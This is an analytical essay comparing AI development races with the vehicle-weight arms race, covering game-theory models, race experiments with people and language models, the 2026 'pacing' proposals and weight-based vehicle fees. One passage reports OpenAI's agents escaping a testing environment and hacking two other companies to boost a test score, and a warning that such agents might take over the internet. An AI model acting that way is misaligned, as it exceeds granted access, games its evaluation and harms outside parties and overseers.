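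For example, suppose the chance of safety is 80 percent, the prize is worth 100 and launching costs 10. If a disaster causes a loss of 1,000, launching is worth −130 and waiting is worth −200. If the loss is 10,000, launching is worth −1,930 and waiting is worth −2,000. Launching is better by 70 in both cases, although both players would be far better off if neither launched.

Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players launch even though they expect to lose. The region grows with the size of the disaster, because a worse disaster raises the prize needed to justify the risk but not the prize needed to start the race. In the example, a player launches if the prize is above 12.5, but launching has positive expected value only if the prize is above 262.5 for a disaster of 1,000, or above 2,512.5 for a disaster of 10,000. Tan also concludes that smaller disasters, or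 "warning shots", would not slow the race.

The argument assumes that a disaster is equally likely whether a player launches or waits, which is the only case in which the disaster doesn't affect the comparison. If waiting instead lowers the chance of disaster from 20 to 19 percent, perhaps because it gives the rival time for more tests, and a disaster means a loss of 10,000, then waiting is worth −1,900 and launching is worth −1,930. The difference can also favour launching. If a player believes that its own system has a 19 percent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 20 percent chance, its advantage from launching first rises from 70 to 171. When the possible disaster is very large, small differences in beliefs about who is safer can matter more than the prize.

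Tan contrasts the model with a 2025 analysis by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which safe development becomes stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan says the results differ because Abraham, Kavner and Moon model players who have not yet started to race. In Tan's model the race is under way, and each player assumes its rival will accelerate. That assumption is strong if players can see when a rival stops and can respond, as they can in one of Fudenberg and Koh's models.

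Exhaust fumes are a closer match than vehicle weight to the risk from AI races. People often buy heavy cars to reduce their own risk in a crash, whereas drivers breathe exhaust fumes along with everyone else. One driver among millions can ignore the fumes from their own car, because it adds almost nothing to the air they breathe. With only two or three leading AI developers, however, each could be responsible for a large part of the danger it faces.

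### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

Gan estimates how much of the pressure to race comes from each of three sources: developers prefer earlier profits, they ignore the danger they impose on one another, and they want to beat their rivals.

The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for capability research. They use 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. When the labs race, they use half their computing power for capability research, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as a scenario rather than a forecast. If a common rule set the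 share used for capability research at the level best for all three labs, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1 percent.

Slowing down helps in this model because safety knowledge builds up over time and lowers the hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. A year of safety research cuts the hazard rate at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Devoting more compute to safety achieves much less if the labs keep racing. Raising safety's share to 25 percent in every lab would lower the chance of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

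In Gan's model, one more month of delay would reduce the racing labs' cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period) by 0.083. This would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 73 percent, but the labs choose not to wait. Gan's discount rate is 0.25 percent a month, so impatience alone would lead a lab to refuse a month's delay only if it reduced cumulative hazard by less than 0.0025. Each of the three labs counts only its own share of the loss, which triples that threshold to 0.0075. Gan attributes the remaining nine tenths or so of the 0.083 to the contest between the labs.

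The contest's share of the extra danger is harder to state because the two problems multiply each other, so the share depends on which one Gan removes first. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm gives three times as much weight, relative to the harm, to everything it gains from speed, including a better chance of winning. Removing the contest first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. If Gan first makes each lab count all of the harm to the industry, removing the contest afterwards closes less than 40 percent of the gap. The average is 65 percent. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the contest closes 69 percent of the gap if Gan does it first, and 44 percent on average.

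These figures depend on how Gan measured the contest. Gan assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, then set the contest's strength to a level that would explain this choice. The measured strength would therefore include anything else that makes real labs hurry, such as overconfidence about safety or pressure from investors. The method also fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, because no strength of contest then makes the labs spend half their compute on capability research.

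Gan's results on the number of competitors are closer to those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues than to Polborn's. If the industry's total danger is fixed and divided among the labs, each lab races harder as the number of labs grows. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs can respond by spending less on capability research, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab published its findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would make all the labs' systems more dangerous, including its own. The labs would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so open-source releases would have a weaker effect in practice.

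The same thought experiment works for cars. If any weight that one driver added immediately appeared on every other car, a heavy car would give its owner no advantage and drivers would have little reason to pay for one. The comparison is less close for danger, because extra weight usually makes a car's owner safer, whereas extra speed increases the danger an AI lab faces. The lab therefore has some reason to slow down even if it cares only about itself, which is why removing the contest has such a large effect in Gan's model.

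### Race games with people and language models

These models are hard to test on real companies because only a few lead the field and outsiders can't see how they divide their budgets. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han instead recruited about 340 people online to play a simulated race for their paper *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

The participants played in pairs, each in the role of a company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward by 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward by 1.5. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. After five rounds, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared the prize. A winner or tied player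 then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose Safe more often with a maximum of 90 percent than with 60 percent, but found no difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand in a separate task, did not predict their choices either. People did choose Unsafe more often when the maximum was 10 percent, a condition Domingos and Han added later.

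The rules help explain why a high maximum had so little effect. If two players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe once against an opponent who always plays Safe earns 110.4 points. With the 90 percent maximum, that player has only a 10 percent chance of losing them, so the average is 99.4 points. With the 10 percent maximum, two players who always choose Unsafe earn about 61 points each on average, slightly more than two who always choose Safe, so that condition is a weak test of whether competition drives people to an outcome that both regret.

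The clearest pattern was that people responded to their opponents. The odds that someone chose Unsafe were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. But on roads, Duong and Scott found only a small and uncertain response to heavier vehicles. The setting could explain the difference, since each participant had one rival and saw every move. The game's history can also explain part of the link between one move and the next, and Domingos and Han warn against treating that link as causal.

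The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect appeared when both players had just chosen Safe, and it was statistically significant in only one of the two main versions of the analysis. Players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent were instead estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again when they were further ahead. Domingos and Han had not planned any of these tests before they collected the data.

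The game also leaves out harm to others, the feature that matters most for the comparison with heavy vehicles. A setback hurts only the player who took the risk. The experiment can therefore show that rivalry leads people to risk their own winnings, but not whether they would be more careful if a setback could also hurt others.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared how seven language models and the human participants played the same game. The table shows how often the people and six of the models chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

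| Player | Share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The people differed much more from one another than copies of the same model did, so a model with an average close to the human one, such as GPT-5.4-nano, doesn't necessarily play as people do. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This is sensible because two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe when the maximum risk is 10 percent, and far worse when it is 90 percent.

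When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A model's usual rate of Unsafe choices is therefore a poor guide to how it would behave if a company told it to win.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It was right 97 percent of the time when recalling the rules, but only 22 percent when updating the state of the game and 17 percent when calculating expected payoffs. Larger and newer models may do much better.

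Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily as the number of players increased, and the payoffs and prompt length changed too, so we can't tell from these results whether extra competitors make a race more dangerous.

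## Whether rival AI developers can slow down together

A believable promise to slow down can be enough in a stag hunt, but not in a prisoner's dilemma. During 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies began saying publicly that they wanted to slow down, so it matters which game they are in.

### The proposals of 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. He later said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

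A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

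On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked for a slowdown. Pacing means advancing AI capability no faster than safety work and institutions can keep up, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for it. The first is that AI has become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, so progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is that a more capable group of agents like those in the July breach might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about these dangers, but he argues that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

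Under Amodei's three-step plan, companies first let in outside evaluators, then companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei says that some of the coordination between companies is "legally challenging" and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis all backed the call within nine hours. Musk wrote "Dario is right", while Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

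On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined US legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. It would also make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable new model to help develop later ones. Amodei said Anthropic would adopt a 14-day wait as an experiment. The same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, with companies proving their safeguards before they pass each limit. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, point out that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

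### Objections from both sides

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and that keep smaller ones out. He wrote that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but don't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. In October, he had objected to a draft bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. He conceded that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

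The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Audits and risk assessments cost a small company a larger share of its income than a big one. The waiting period applies only to frontier models that are much more capable than earlier ones, so it mostly burdens the leaders. As a reason for covering small companies, VandeHei and Allen mention that people can download some smaller models and customize them until few safeguards are left.

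In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei proposed slowing the race. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader, whatever its motives.

Other critics think the plan is far too weak. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a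 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from one forecasting model, so they don't confirm each other. But the true delay would have to be more than twice as long as either estimate for the wait to provide the extra year Amodei hoped for.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström thinks the driver should stop, and likens Amodei's offer to slowing down to about 85.

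Amodei also defends Anthropic's broader strategy, a "race to the top" in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one for safer practices and one for superintelligence. He argues that this isn't worth it if the best practices are still inadequate.

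### When restraint is the best reply to restraint

Suppose that two developers each decide whether to build a system far more capable than people. If neither builds it, each gets 0. A developer that builds alone causes a disaster with probability *q*, which costs both developers *D*. Otherwise it wins a prize worth *W*. Its expected gain from building is

(1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*.

Holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back if this is zero or less, which means that

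*q* ≥ *W* / (*W* + *D*).

The threshold is 50 percent if a disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad (*D* = 9*W*), and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Developers can therefore prefer restraint even when they think disaster is unlikely, provided they think it would be bad enough compared with the benefit of winning.

The calculation changes if the rival is going to build anyway. Suppose that when both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, that losing has a payoff of −*L*, and that only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Building is then worth (1 − *q*)(*W* − *L*)/2 − *qD*, and holding back is worth −(1 − *q*)*L* − *qD*. Building is better by (1 − *q*)(*W* + *L*)/2. The size of the disaster cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, so a developer still does best by building when its rival builds.

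The table shows the expected payoffs when *W* and *L* are 100, *D* is 900 and *q* is 20 percent. Higher numbers are better.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets −260, B gets −100 |
| A builds | A gets −100, B gets −260 | A gets −180, B gets −180 |

This game is a stag hunt, in which each developer prefers to hold back if the other holds back and to build if the other builds. If *q* falls to 5 percent, building alone is worth 50 instead of −100, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The shared danger has the same effect as the small fee on heavy cars, which also turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

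The threshold depends on each developer's beliefs. If A puts the chance of disaster at 20 percent and B puts it at 5 percent, B will build regardless of what A does. A knows this, so it will build too. Trust alone is therefore not enough for an agreement. The more optimistic developer also has to become more worried or face some penalty.

The result that racing is the best reply to racing depends on assuming that only the winner's system is dangerous. If each system instead has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of disaster is 36 percent when both developers build. With the other numbers unchanged, a developer facing a rival that builds gets −324 by building and −260 by holding back. Holding back is then better whether or not the rival builds.

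This last case is close to what Grace has in mind. Grace distinguishes between people who are racing and a situation that rewards racing. If chess champions play aggressively in a room where all the prizes are for checkers, that doesn't make it a chess tournament. Likewise, the fact that AI companies are hurrying doesn't show that hurrying is in their interest. Grace thinks the distinction matters because people use the supposed need to win to justify imposing large risks on others and giving up on persuading rivals to slow down.

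Grace compares AI developers to cities that each rush to bring a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. This comparison may make restraint look easier than it is. Soldiers in a Trojan horse attack the city that let them in, so a cautious city is safe from its neighbour's horse. A large AI disaster could also harm the developers that held back, so a developer that expects a rival to build can be better off building too.

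### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

In these games each developer chooses once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time and respond to each other. A firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the capability frontier is at or below the threshold. Once the frontier passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard rate that stays the same or rises as the frontier moves further ahead. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

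Until then, a firm's profit grows at a rate *a* for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at a rate *b* for each unit of its rival's, with *a* greater than *b*. If both firms start level at the safety threshold and pace, they advance at speed *g* and their profits grow at the rate *g*(*a* − *b*). With a discount rate *r*, the total value of those profits, as a multiple of current annual profit, is

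1 / [*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)].

If both race, their profits grow faster, at the rate *a* − *b*, but they may lose everything. Suppose the hazard rate is a constant *h* whenever the frontier is above the threshold. Racing is then worth

1 / [*r* + *h* − (*a* − *b*)].

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*).

The left side is the danger that the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up.

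A second cutoff determines whether a firm would slow down by itself. Suppose a firm is slightly ahead of a rival that will always race. If the leader keeps to the safety threshold for a while, it avoids the hazard *h* but gives up (1 − *g*)*a* in profit growth. The rival's progress hurts the leader at the same rate either way, so *b* drops out. The leader therefore gains by slowing only if *h* is greater than (1 − *g*)*a*, which is higher than the cutoff for joint pacing. When *h* is between the two cutoffs, both firms want to pace together but neither wants to do it alone.

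For example, suppose *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4 a year, safety advances at half the speed of racing, and the firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. The cutoffs are then hazard rates of 0.1 and 0.3 a year.

| Hazard rate per year | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.7 | 10 | Racing only |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 5 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.35 | 6.7 | 2.5 | Pacing only |

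In the middle row, as in a stag hunt, the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing there by threatening to race forever if either one speeds up. A firm that speeds up gains no lasting lead because its rival immediately races too. As long as firms can see each other's progress, pacing can last whenever both prefer it to joint racing.

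The top row is more worrying for everyone else. With a hazard rate of 0.05 a year, a disaster would come after 20 years on average, yet both firms would still prefer that they both race, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, the firms weigh only their own lost profits, which leaves out most of the harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted some of that harm.

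Tan's model leads to the opposite conclusion because each player assumes that its rival will accelerate and that waiting won't make a disaster less likely. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger immediately, and its rival may slow down in response. But the two models agree more than they seem to, because at hazard rates between the cutoffs, a firm that expects its rival to race forever will race too, even though it could lose everything.

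Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, because pacing then reduces growth by less. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.12, and a hazard rate of 0.15 is enough to rule out permanent racing. In practice nobody knows where the safety threshold is, so two companies that agreed to stay below it could still disagree about whether they had passed it.

In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh describe, the leader also has to give up its lead, waiting while the follower races to catch up. Both then advance together. Amodei hopes that coordinated pacing would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would require the follower to accept staying behind. If the frontier is too far above the safety threshold, waiting would mean losing so much growth, and leaving the firms exposed to danger for so long, that the leader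 prefers to race. An agreement may therefore be harder to reach the longer companies put it off.

Sacks made a related argument in September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their call was "just another bid for regulatory capture". That doesn't follow in the models, where a company in the middle row could sincerely want joint pacing and still refuse to slow down alone. But a leader that believed the danger was above the higher cutoff would slow down even if its rivals kept racing. Anthropic's promised 14-day wait and its six-week delay in starting to train its next model are small steps of this kind. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay alone would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

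### Progress that rivals can't see

The threat to race in response works only if firms notice when a rival speeds up. AI companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it. A firm can race in secret during the lag. By the time its rival finds out, the rival can't catch up, because both are now moving at full speed and the firm is already ahead.

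In the example with a hazard rate of 0.15, pacing is worth 6.7 to each firm. A firm that races unseen for *L* years before its rival responds gets 5 + *L*, so pacing holds if the rival responds within 20 months. With a hazard rate of 0.12, the limit falls to about 8 months because the firms have less to lose from a race. Above the higher cutoff, pacing can hold however long the rival takes to respond.

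Delaying a model's release for safety reasons can therefore make a company's progress harder for rivals to follow, if the company keeps using and improving the model internally. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, so the gap between internal and released models could grow. Placing outside evaluators inside companies could reduce this problem by revealing internal progress earlier.

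The model probably understates the importance of internal AI systems. It assumes that a system creates neither profit nor danger until it is deployed, but OpenAI's agents broke into other companies during a test. Internal systems also help build their successors, which is why Amodei proposed a waiting period.

### The argument from less careful rivals

The argument for continuing is that a careful developer that slows down may lose the lead to a careless one. American politicians make this argument mainly about China. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Vice President Vance's concern that Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." if they paused to work on safety, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's statement that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

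Amodei accepts a milder version. In his September essay he wrote that democracies can slow down only as far as American companies' lead over authoritarian governments allows, because beyond that point Chinese projects that have not slowed down will pull ahead. In November he rejected a general pause partly for this reason, and partly because he thinks AI has great benefits and companies can build it safely.

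The argument is strong if the leader gets only one chance to decide. Take the same stakes as before, with a prize of 100, a loss of 100 for coming second and a loss of 900 in a disaster. Suppose the leader has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster if it continues, and otherwise wins. Continuing is then worth −50 on average. If the leader stops and its rival stops too, it gets 0. If it stops and a rival with a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster continues, it gets −340 on average. The leader should therefore stop only if it is at least 85 percent sure that the rival will follow. If the rival's chance of causing a disaster were also 15 percent, 77 percent would be enough.

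A leader that can monitor its rival and resume development needs less confidence that the rival will slow down too. If the rival doesn't, the leader loses part of its lead but can resume while it is still ahead. This is the reasoning behind Lifland's proposal to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that the United States is serious, and try hard to negotiate. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

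How much time this allows is disputed. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Amodei puts more weight on what the United States can do alone, including restricting exports. The disagreement matters less for the waiting period itself, because a delay of two to five months could fit within a fairly short lead.

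Arbel and Tokson question whether a lead is worth so much, arguing that the competition has no finish line and that a leader's discoveries soon help its rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. If followers depend on the leader in this way, a slowdown by the leader would slow them too, and the leader would lose less of its lead than Amodei fears.

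This reply is weaker if AI can speed up its own development, since a short lead could then grow quickly. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that. But they wrote in May 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei dates to that summer. Their point about copying also doesn't show that a rival would stop at the leader's level once it caught up.

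Every developer can also easily believe that it is the careful one. If two companies each think the other is more reckless, both will conclude that they have a duty to stay ahead, and both will race. Outsiders who compared the companies' safety work might settle some of these disagreements, but they could also find that one company is more careful, which would strengthen its case for staying ahead.

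A driver who decides against a heavy pickup becomes more vulnerable to the heavy vehicles already on the road, but doesn't give a reckless driver any new power. An AI developer that drops back may lose its place to a more reckless one, because only a few developers can be at the capability frontier, whereas there can be any number of heavy vehicles. A few AI companies could also agree to slow down much more easily than drivers could agree to buy lighter vehicles, because millions of drivers buy vehicles years apart and none could credibly threaten to respond to the others' choices.

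## Fees on vehicle weight

Millions of drivers can't negotiate about which cars to buy, but a government can charge each of them for the danger that a heavy vehicle adds. In the two-driver example, any fee above 2 led both drivers to choose light cars. To set a real fee, a government needs to estimate the harm in money and find something measurable to charge for.

### The price of 1,000 pounds

Anderson and Auffhammer derive a fee in their working paper from three numbers. An extra 1,000 pounds in one vehicle raises the chance that a collision kills someone in the other by 0.0011. Each year, 3.65 percent of vehicles are in a collision with another vehicle. The value of a statistical life, the sum that official cost-benefit studies assign to preventing one expected death, was $5.8 million at the US Department of Transportation. The harm from 1,000 pounds is therefore

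0.0011 × 0.0365 × $5,800,000 ≈ $233 a year,

or 2.1 cents a mile for a vehicle that travels 11,000 miles.

Anderson and Auffhammer count only the weight above 1,850 pounds, about the weight of a Smart car. The average 2005 vehicle weighed 3,616 pounds, so its extra weight cost other people about $411 a year. The table shows their national totals, which also allow for three-vehicle crashes. The last column is each total divided by the 140 billion gallons of gasoline Americans used in 2005.

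| Harm included | Cost per year | Cost per gallon |
|---|---|---|
| Weight that vehicles gained after 1989 | $38 billion | $0.27 |
| All weight above 1,850 pounds | $102 billion | $0.73 |
| All weight above 1,850 pounds, plus deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists | $151 billion | $1.08 |

In the 2014 journal version, Anderson and Auffhammer put the full cost about a tenth lower, at $136 billion a year or $0.97 a gallon.

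A third of the $151 billion is the cost of all pedestrian, cyclist and motorcyclist deaths in crashes with cars or light trucks. Anderson and Auffhammer spread this cost evenly at 1.65 cents a mile, regardless of vehicle weight. The driver of a Smart car would pay the same rate as the driver of a pickup, so this part of the fee gives people a reason to drive less but not to choose a lighter vehicle.

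Charging for all the harm that extra weight does to others makes sense even though the weight seems to shift deaths from one vehicle to another without changing the total much, because buyers already count the protection they get. In the estimates that control for drivers' ages and seat belts, an extra 1,000 pounds gives the buyer protection worth about $212 a year and does $212 of harm to others. A charge for that harm cancels out the value of the protection, so someone who wanted the weight only for safety has no reason to pay for a bigger vehicle and its fuel, though someone who needs to tow a boat may still think it worth the money.

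The $233 figure could be too low or too high. It excludes injuries and is based on the assumption that heavy vehicles don't crash more often than light ones. Earlier studies that Anderson and Auffhammer cite found that light trucks were 13 to 45 percent more likely than cars to be in a multi-vehicle collision, although careless drivers may account for some of the difference.

Newer crash data suggest a lower fee. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an extra 500 pounds on a pickup that already weighs over 4,000 pounds is associated with 7 more deaths a year among drivers of other cars, per million pickups. At $5.8 million a death, that is about $81 a year per 1,000 pounds. The same calculation gives $23 for a heavy SUV and less than $12 for a light car. These amounts are too low because they leave out passengers and people in other SUVs and pickups. But they suggest that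 the fee should start at around 4,000 pounds and be higher for pickups, rather than be the same for every pound.

Li estimates the harm per vehicle instead of per pound. Over its life, a light truck does $2,444 more harm to other people than a car does, in 2006 dollars. In the magazine Resources, Li describes simulating a purchase tax of that amount, using a demand model based on vehicle sales from 1999 to 2006. In 2006 the tax would have cut sales of new light trucks by 12.3 percent and raised sales of new cars by 8.8 percent. It would also have prevented the 204 deaths that Li attributes to the arms race, about 0.5 percent of the national total. That figure includes injuries, with 20 incapacitating injuries counted as one death.

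On these figures, almost nine in ten buyers of light trucks would have paid the tax and bought one anyway. The tax could still have worked, because a corrective tax should remove only the trucks that are worth less to their buyers than the harm they do. But a government that mainly wants to prevent deaths would get little from a tax of this size.

### Taxing weight or taxing fuel

The most accurate charge would depend on both a vehicle's weight and the distance it travels, because a heavy vehicle endangers others only when it is driven. But the government would need a reliable mileage figure for every vehicle. Anderson and Auffhammer therefore ask whether a fuel tax would do nearly as well. A fuel tax is easy to collect, and drivers of heavier vehicles pay more per mile because each extra 1,000 pounds reduces fuel economy by about 4.5 miles per gallon.

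The comparison of the two taxes covered 8,201 combinations of model and year from 1997 to 2006. The weight and mileage tax averaged 5.4 cents a mile, including the flat charge for harm to pedestrians and motorcyclists. A fuel tax of $1.08 a gallon differed from it by an average of 0.69 cents a mile, or about $76 a year. For 95 percent of the models, the difference was less than 2 cents a mile.

A fuel tax charges too little for heavy but efficient vehicles, such as the diesel Mercedes E320 CDI, and too much for light ones that burn a lot of fuel, such as the Ford GT sports car. Few people drive a Ford GT, so the fuel tax was a good substitute for a weight fee on the vehicles of that period.

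Electric cars pay no fuel tax. At Anderson and Auffhammer's rates, a 4,500-pound electric car would owe about $800 a year under the weight and mileage tax. That is more than ten times the average gap they found between the two taxes, and the gap grows with battery size. A tax on a proxy for harm works only while the proxy tracks the harm, which would also be a concern for a tax on the computing power that AI developers use.

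A yearly charge on weight would cover electric cars without requiring anyone to report mileage, but it would be less fair, because someone who drives 3,000 miles a year would pay as much as someone who drives 30,000.

### Fees in force

France taxes a passenger car's weight once, when the car is first registered there. Service-Public's *Tax on the mass in running order of passenger vehicles (mass penalty)* gives the scale for 2026. The first 1,499 kg are free. Each kilogram from 1,500 up costs €10, and the rate rises in steps to €30 for each kilogram from 2,000 up. Each rate applies only to the kilograms in its own band, as with income tax. The buyer of a 1,950 kg petrol car pays €6,775 in tax, compared with €4,520 under the 2025 scale and about €1,500 under the 2022 scale.

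Even the lowest French rate is above the American estimate of harm, which is $233 a year per 1,000 pounds. That is about $0.51 per kilogram a year, or $7.70 over a car's 15-year life. In a July 2026 reply to a member of parliament, published in the Assemblée nationale's *Malus écologique et économique*, the transport ministry justifies the tax by the extra energy that heavy cars use, so preventing crash deaths is not the tax's main purpose.

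Electric cars are exempt. They were due to start paying in July 2026, with 600 kg deducted from their weight, but the budget that parliament passed in February kept all of them exempt for the rest of the year, according to the leasing company Alphabet's guide *Fiscalité et réglementation des véhicules d’entreprise en 2026* (2026). Plug-in hybrids can usually deduct 200 kg.

Norway's registration tax treats electric and combustion cars even more unequally. The Norwegian Tax Administration's *What is the one-off registration tax?* lists a charge on all cars of 12.71 kroner for each kilogram above 500. The older part of the tax adds a second weight charge for combustion cars, which the leasing company Ayvens puts at 260 kroner for each kilogram above 1,200 in 2026. An extra kilogram on a heavy petrol car is therefore taxed over twenty times as much as one on an electric car, although it is no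 more dangerous.

Electric cars make up 95 percent of new cars in Norway, according to the Norwegian government's *Main tax policy features*. Almost every buyer therefore pays only the low rate. At about 10 kroner to the dollar, that rate is roughly a sixth of the American estimate of lifetime harm. The tax has done more to steer people towards electric cars than towards light ones. The Norwegian EV Association's *Norwegian EV policy* describes how the purchase tax has gradually shifted from weight towards emissions.

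Washington DC charges a yearly registration fee that rises with weight. The rates in DC DMV's *Vehicle registration fees*, which took effect on March 30, 2026, are $70 for a passenger vehicle under 3,500 pounds, $175 up to 4,999 pounds, $300 up to 5,999 and $550 or more from 6,000. An owner who moves from a 3,400-pound car to a 6,000-pound SUV pays $480 more a year. Anderson and Auffhammer's rate would add about $600, so the city's fee is fairly close to their estimate. Owners of battery-electric cars under 5,000 pounds can subtract 1,000 pounds when calculating the fee, and owners of new ones pay only $40 a year for the first two years.

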